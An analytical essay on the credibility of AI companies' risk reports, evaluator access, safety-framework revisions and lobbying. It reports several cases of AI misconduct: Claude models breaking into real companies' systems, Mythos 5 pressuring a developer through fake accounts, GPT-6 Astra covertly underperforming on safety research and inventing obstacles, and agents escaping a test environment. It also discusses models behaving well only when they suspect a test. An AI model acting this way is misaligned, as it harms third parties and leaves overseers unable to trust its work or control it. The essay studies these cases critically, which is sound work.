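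Anthropic's confidence that its models' behaviour shows no pervasive, serious misalignment rests on four arguments, which concern earlier models, training methods that Anthropic had designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" if they are independent. If each had a one-in-four chance of being misleading, all four would be misleading in one case out of 256. But a single flaw could affect several of them. For instance, if models behave well whenever they suspect a test, the tests of both the earlier and the current models were misleading.

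The step about safeguards is the easiest for an outsider to doubt. Anthropic argues that a model plotting something serious would have to think about it so often that monitoring would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic did not notice its models breaking into real companies during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through the records.

Anthropic says it judged the total risk to be "very low" but raised the rating to "low" "in an abundance of caution" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already rated one part of the risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so by its own premises the total had to be at least "low" even without extra caution.

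The labels are also broad enough to hide a trend. Bowman and colleagues had already used "very low" in October 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Someone who saw only "very low" would have thought that nothing had changed, while the company believed that the risk was rising. The comparison with February is also inexact, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month called this danger "Sabotage" and used a different argument.

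The August verdict covers models that existed on July 15, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and the ways their misalignment could spoil later models. It does not apply to superhuman AI. Anthropic does list the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow, and the misalignment section includes about a page titled "Looking forward". In April the company was more direct about the near future, writing that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

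### A threshold of two

The section on automated research shows how much the choice of threshold and wording can affect how readers understand a finding. Anthropic's threshold for when recursive self-improvement may start to be a concern is "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the rate before AI began to help. The company said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

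METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. At that speed, a year of progress at the old pace takes about 185 days, compared with 182.5 at a speed-up of exactly two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

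The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company saying publicly that it had become less confident. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives one reason: models now score close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, so those tests can no longer show whether a limit has been passed. Still, a reader of the public version would probably have assumed a comfortable margin, when there was hardly any. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold since its previous report.

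METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

### Findings that did the companies no favours

The August report also admits mistakes that a company bent on looking good would have left out. Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but they did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts that traffic at 133 million chats. Anthropic also disclosed that it had once let unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring, and that it had graded models on their written reasoning, which can teach them to write reasoning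 that looks innocent. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected Anthropic to publish them all.

The Next Web considers the missing filters the most serious finding in the document, and notes that most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. The report did disclose the missing filters, but placing a finding in the fourth section of a 186-page report does not draw attention to it.

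On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside firm. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and that the search missed some. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as bad.

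In September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal what they did. Its first accounts were less critical. In a letter to Congress, it said that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but it later withdrew that line, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributes the incidents to poor security but also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults, though evidently without prompting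 enough precautions.

Disclosure brought Anthropic some trouble. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including how one of its models had tried to obtain money and how close it came. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not. Unwelcome findings can also produce harsh headlines. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) took the quoted phrase from Anthropic's own risk assessment.

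But staying silent would also have been risky for Anthropic. The victims had to be told something, and any of them could have gone to the press. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors who learned of the break-ins afterwards could have sued. Anthropic could not have hidden a separate incident, which Britain's AISI found and published on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people. In one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code. These disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic reports serious incidents that others already know about or may discover, but weaker evidence that it reports findings nobody else could discover.

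*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November, is better evidence on that point. It reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had watched the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause.

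Outsiders would have had little chance of spotting this pattern, so OpenAI could probably have kept it quiet. It had commercial reasons to do so, since a customer who reads the finding may wonder whether the model also quietly does bad work on other jobs it disapproves of. But disclosing it earned OpenAI some credit with researchers and regulators, and let it present the behaviour more favourably. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

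OpenAI's result also makes one of Anthropic's claims look less secure, although Anthropic's models and monitors are different. In August, Anthropic judged that safeguards would probably prevent serious harm from poor work spread thinly across safety research, the first of its eight routes to catastrophe. Three months later, OpenAI found a model doing something very similar, and OpenAI's monitors had mostly failed to detect it.

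### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good results less reassuring. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and that a test exposes it in 8 of them. Of the 92 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Now suppose that three out of four dangerous models that would have failed recognise the test and behave safely. The test then catches only 2 dangerous models, and 8 of the 98 that pass are dangerous. Passing now lowers the chance only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

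For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic found patterns of internal activity associated with the thought of being tested, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test, though suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways.

Anthropic argued in August that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests, though it listed as a limitation that the problem could be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them a great deal, particularly if a model is dangerous, because such a model has the most reason to behave well when watched. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they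 tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may be better trained or better at recognising tests, and either explanation would predict the same scores.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. The Claude models that broke into real companies had been told they were in a simulation, and a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do if it believed the consequences were real. Some alarming test results could therefore overstate how badly a model would behave in ordinary use. But the break-ins also show that a model can do real damage when it wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

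### What METR found when it read the originals

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to unpublished material. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version, and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. It was more critical of the company's arguments in later reviews.

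| Anthropic's assessment | Verdict | Did METR agree with it? | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Yes | The evidence was inadequate |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Yes, as a best guess | Limited abilities were the main reason for low risk, not safeguards or alignment training |
| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Yes | The models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

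The February assessment relied partly on a survey of staff about what the model could do. METR (2026) objected in May that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a small error that could have been accidental. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the verdict on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field, supported the verdict.

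The October review of the misalignment section matters most. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the models were probably safe because they weren't capable enough to do anything catastrophic. That reassurance weakens with each more capable release, whereas good behavior produced by training may carry over to stronger models. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that methods like those it used would detect a higher risk.

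They had also read examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic says it redacts risk reports because some text would help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets. The first reason could well apply to examples of failed monitoring. Whatever the motive, readers of the public version got too favourable a picture of the safeguards on a point that the verdict depended on.

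Anthropic had the right to veto this review but did not use it. The company asked for minor wording changes, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change.

### Late cards, missing cards and falling scores

Anthropic is the easiest company to criticise in this way because it publishes the most. In 2025 its competitors sometimes released a model without a card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

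None of this proves that the companies were hiding bad results. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, and a rushed launch could equally explain a late card. But customers were already using Gemini and Grok when the cards appeared, too late to influence their decision to start. California's law has since made it risky for a large developer to skip the card for a new frontier model. The law does not require a public card for a model that stays inside the company, as Model 2 did. Anthropic reported on that model under its own policy.

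The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, had an average score of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI's from 49 to 35, and Anthropic's from 51 to 46. The average fell partly because the researchers made the questions more demanding and scored a different group of companies. IBM still scored 95, so a company can answer most of the questions if it wants to, although IBM has less to lose than OpenAI from telling competitors how it builds its models. The index covers everything from training data to energy use, so a company could score well and still leave out its worst test result.

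### Evaluators inside the companies

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers much the same access to its internal systems as its own staff. Anthropic compared the six researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organisations. Before these arrangements, evaluators mostly worked on single projects, such as METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

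| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Each assessor, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Payment is less of a concern with METR than with most auditors because it is funded by donations and has said that it takes no money from AI companies for evaluating them, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire is a for-profit company that sells tools for studying the internals of AI models, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in it in 2025. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all such ties, that companies accept standard terms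 so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has. The last point is the strongest, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners over findings it dislikes.

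METR's published reviews have found more wrong with Anthropic's arguments than any other reader has, which is evidence against the suspicion that METR will be lenient with its friends. Its access has also been useful, because Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because it was preparing files for METR. But METR has agreed with every overall verdict in the table above, and outsiders can't tell whether it would publish a disagreement as readily as an agreement. They also can't check its reasons when the evidence is confidential, though METR does say when a redaction affects its conclusions.

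Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to test whether a model would try to escape control. An accountant can check a balance sheet because there are agreed rules for what counts as a debt. Six evaluators with full access can find out whether Anthropic ran the tests it describes, but not whether passing them means a model is safe.

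### How to tell whether omissions are systematic

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues tested whether medical journals left out unwelcome findings by comparing 74 antidepressant studies in the US drug regulator's files with what the journals had published. The regulator considered 38 of the studies positive, and 37 of those were published. Among the other 36 studies, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective, and only 3 were published with the disappointing result intact. Turner's group could find this out, while journal readers could not, because drug companies had to register their studies with the regulator, so its files included the failures too.

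Before a model finishes training, AI developers could give a regulator or an embedded evaluator a list of planned tests. Someone could then compare the list with the system card and count how many good and bad results were left out. Some questions should be the same for every company. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking, for instance, how long internal models work without a person steering them, and whether the developer has tried to train a model to fool its monitors.

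Evaluators who have seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a risk report could also classify each redaction by whether the missing text would have made the risk look higher or lower. If 20 redactions were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would conceal bad news only about 2 percent of the time. A lopsided count would not prove that the company was trying to make the risk look lower, because a careful company should keep its security weaknesses secret, and those are also bad news. Redactions from staff surveys or estimates of research speed would be stronger evidence, since that information would be of little use to a terrorist.

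Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the European Commission's AI Office should already have much of what it needs to check whether their system cards leave out unwelcome findings. The office could compare the confidential reports they send it with the public system cards and publish the totals without revealing any company's secrets. Meta refused to sign, so its models would be missing from the comparison.

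## Whether companies act on their own warnings

Even evaluators inside Anthropic cannot easily tell whether its leaders believe the results of its tests. The best evidence is what the leaders give up in response to those results. A worried company might promise to stop at a dangerous point and keep its word, support laws that would bind it, or slow down while competitors carry on. These actions are weaker evidence if the company later rewrites the promise, the law mostly hurts others, or the company needed the delay anyway.

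### Promises that change between versions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations they published for their revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound them, what the company would disclose or what would happen next. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

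In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, 64 percent of material changes failed Zhu's test, and 30 percent failed a lenient version that accepts a vague mention such as "procedural commitments changed". Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to fully identify 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened commitments.

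| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
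| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

Some of the unannounced changes matter for superhuman AI. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version mentions only "historical rates", which makes it much harder to hold the company to the threshold. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but it made this optional and did not include the change among the twelve it listed.

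The 75 percent figure makes the companies look worse than it should because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, just under half of all material changes weakened the companies' commitments. Zhu's method also counts a minor change of wording the same as the loss of a major promise.

The figures on silence have a different weakness. Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding and all the independent checks. Zhu was the only person who coded any of the data. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had identified a change fully or only vaguely, but they mostly agreed about which changes it had not mentioned at all. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent figure. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings appeared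 in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time if developers were equally likely to stay silent about either kind of change.

Zhu does not accuse anyone of concealment, since the people who write these explanations may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added. There is also no comparable figure for other industries. But anyone who relied on the companies' summaries would have thought their promises were holding up better than they were.

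California requires large developers to justify a material change to their framework within 30 days, but not to list every commitment they altered. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

In a widely noticed change, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause AI development on February 24, 2026. The original policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep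 up with the safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pausing deployment.

Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risk it had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

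The obvious objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The original policy allowed for an emergency in which a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it, but ordinary commercial rivalry falls far short of that.

Anthropic's best defence is that it made the promise partly to set an example. Other companies did publish frameworks, and lawmakers drew on them, but if nobody else would accept a binding pause, the promise had lost much of its purpose. Dropping it openly was also better than keeping it on paper and breaking it. Still, anyone who had joined, funded or trusted Anthropic because of the promise learned that the company would withdraw it under pressure.

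Anthropic's new policy in effect replaced its promise to stop with a requirement for regular risk reports, sometimes with outside review. TIME reported that the policy still commits the company to delay development if its own leaders judge both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. By September Anthropic was arguably in the lead, but in August it had rated the risk from its models "low".

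### What the companies lobbied for

Laws solve the problem Anthropic described, because they bind competitors too. A company that believes its own warnings should therefore want at least some AI laws. The table compares four developers' positions on the EU's AI Act, two California bills and the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. SB 1047, the earlier California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

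| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal pre-emption of state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the code of practice | Asked for a narrower bill, then gave it qualified support | Endorsed it | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| OpenAI | Sought lighter duties for general-purpose models; signed the code | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Asked for pre-emption |
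| Google | Sought lighter duties for general-purpose models; signed the code | Opposed it | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it | Lobbied for the ban |
| Meta | Refused to sign the code | Opposed it | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it | Lobbied for the ban |

Meta's record is consistent, since its leaders mostly played down extreme risks and opposed the rules meant to prevent them. OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its warnings. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that systems like GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. Six days before he signed the extinction statement, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Two of its former researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo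 and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws. That request went further than opposing one bill, which a company might do because it wants a better one. Two months later, Altman argued against mandatory approval in the Senate. That August, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. He contributed his own money, not OpenAI's. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he and Altman published an essay in November 2026 proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Brockman may have changed his mind after that summer's incidents, in which case the group's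 spending should change too.

Google is a milder case of the same mismatch. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, signed the extinction statement, but the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban on state laws.

Anthropic's record is better but imperfect. It asked California to drop a proposed state agency from SB 1047 and to bar the attorney general from suing before any harm occurred. After amendments partly met these requests, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The MisAnthropic Statement says, with some justification, that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. Elon Musk, who had his own AI company to protect, supported SB 1047 more plainly than Amodei did.

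### Who would pay for each rule

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53's main duties also don't apply to small firms. Both bills put the costs on the big developers, and most of them resisted, so regulatory capture explains these fights poorly. The companies seem to have been trying to avoid expense, as ordinary businesses do, more than to impose it on others.

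A dispute in October 2026 gives the charge more substance. David Sacks, who advises the White House, wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ training operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold. Reaching the draft's threshold would take about 7 million hours on a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the cost falls as chips improve.

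Sacks is right that the number is too low to single out the leading companies. Whether the bill would crush start-ups depends on its other provisions. A revenue floor like California's would exempt nearly all of them, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. If Anthropic resisted such a floor, that would be real evidence of regulatory capture.

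Amodei's views on state laws and liability count against the charge that Anthropic wants regulation for its own protection. A company with that aim would ask Congress to override state laws and protect companies that comply with federal law from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei rejecting both ideas. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas and thinks that "simply complying with AI legislation" should not protect a company from liability. That would leave Anthropic exposed to stricter state laws and to lawsuits from injured customers.

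His proposal for a waiting period is harder to judge. It would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new model to help build the next one. Suppose each generation of models takes six months and the leading company is half a generation, or three months, ahead. If every company has to wait two months per generation and makes no progress during the wait, the lead grows to four months. If only models that advance the frontier trigger the wait, the follower keeps its old pace and catches up in a year. The proposal could therefore protect Anthropic's lead or destroy it, depending on which models trigger the wait, and few voters would read the clause that specifies this.

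### The call to slow down

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began when its agents escaped from a test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei also signed. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

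The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to make a slowdown possible but did not ask for one to begin. Signing therefore required little sacrifice, particularly since OpenAI supported the effort in a company statement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter shows that worry was common among staff, but it provides little evidence of what they or their employers would sacrifice.

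In September, Amodei went further and proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, but made the other two steps depend on others. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call.

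President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within two days of CEOs calling for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His allies called the worries overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, replied to Amodei, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier," and told the companies to stop pretending they needed permission to slow down (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Sacks preferred product liability to an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

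Sacks was right that no law stops a company from slowing down by itself. But Amodei mainly wanted companies to slow down together, and competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. That is why he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support.

By October, lawmakers and the White House saw AI leaders as "a monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). Speaking out therefore had a downside, at least for companies that wanted favours from the administration.

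On November 30, Amodei published his second essay on pacing and announced what Anthropic was already doing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the main steps:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January.
- It paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.
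- It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of its capabilities research.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later ones more capable.

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic very little, because its researchers can go on using their previous model. If the new one would make their work 20 percent faster, they lose less than three days of progress. Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Even if it took six more generations to reach a dangerous model, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

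Moving the staff is more convincing, because someone working on security cannot also be making the next model smarter. The six-week delay could also hurt Anthropic. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Evidently, investors either did not think the company had given up much or expected regulation to slow its competitors too, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

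OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet. Any company might stop to fix a failure like that, if only to limit its legal exposure. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes the delay better evidence that the company takes its own forecasts seriously.

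*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits on the day of Amodei's essay. Sacks called Amodei's new plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). That objection is in tension with his September one, when he told the companies to restrain themselves. By November one of them had begun to, if only slightly. The request for a law had also become less of an empty gesture. Parekh points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so Amodei might get one, although Trump could veto it.

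### When "we can't stop alone" is an excuse

Companies that warn of disaster but keep building AI say that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone worse. Suppose two laboratories can each race or slow down. If only one slows down, it loses business worth 10 to its rival. The chance of a disaster is 10 percent if both race, 9 percent if only one does, and 4 percent if neither does.

If each laboratory counts a disaster as a loss of 100, it does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and expect to lose 10 each, although they would expect to lose only 4 each if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a law requiring both to slow down would leave both better off. If they count a disaster as a loss of 500, each would slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. At 2,000, each should slow down even if the other races, because slowing down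 alone cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is worth 20, and gives up only 10.

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone should put the loss far above 2,000. Lost sales are then a very weak reason to keep racing. The defence works only if slowing down alone would hardly reduce the danger, or would increase it. Anthropic argues this when it says that the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is plausible for a company that would be replaced within weeks by one with worse safeguards. It is much less plausible for a company in the lead, since one that is three months ahead could take six weeks for caution and still be six weeks ahead.

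Amodei's account of his own strategy also makes the defence harder to accept. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company sets a good example and the others follow. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always became more interested in it. If a single company can change its competitors' behaviour that way, acting alone is not futile. Perhaps only practices that require little sacrifice spread, but then the strategy would fail for the measures that matter most, such as a pause.

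He also calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but only "infeasible" fits the collective-action defence. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so he would not want to stop even if everyone else agreed to. That view is coherent, but it is different from saying that competition forces companies to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with verification because neither side would trust the other. A company that kept building only because its competitors did would have good reason to support such an agreement.

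A sincere company could make its excuse testable by publishing in advance what it would do if its competitors agreed to do the same, and letting an outsider judge whether they had agreed. It would also take the precautions that barely reduce its lead, and lobby for binding rules even while it was ahead. Anthropic does some of this. OpenAI did much less in 2024 and 2025, when it opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws.

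Anthropic's next decision is due in January. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, and that it would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He has not said what progress would satisfy him or what would persuade him to stop. If Anthropic gave METR's evaluators its criteria before restarting, they could report whether the company had met them.

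## What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced its January delay eleven days after its shares began trading. It had published a prospectus to sell those shares, and a company can have to pay far more for leaving something important out of a prospectus than out of an essay or a system card. In September The State of AI argued that existential risk had so far been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". With a prospectus, officers, directors and four big banks would have to vouch for what the company said.

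### How liability shapes a warning

If Anthropic had left a known danger out of its prospectus and the shares had dropped by $20 when the danger came to light, buyers of the 980 million shares in the offering could have claimed nearly $20 billion. A lawyer would have needed perhaps an hour to add a sentence about the danger.

Lawyers therefore list remote dangers along with likely ones, so investors learn little from seeing a danger on the list. Lawyers also prefer vague wording, because it covers more of what could go wrong, and they reuse phrases that have worked well for other companies. The result is boilerplate that would fit almost any business.

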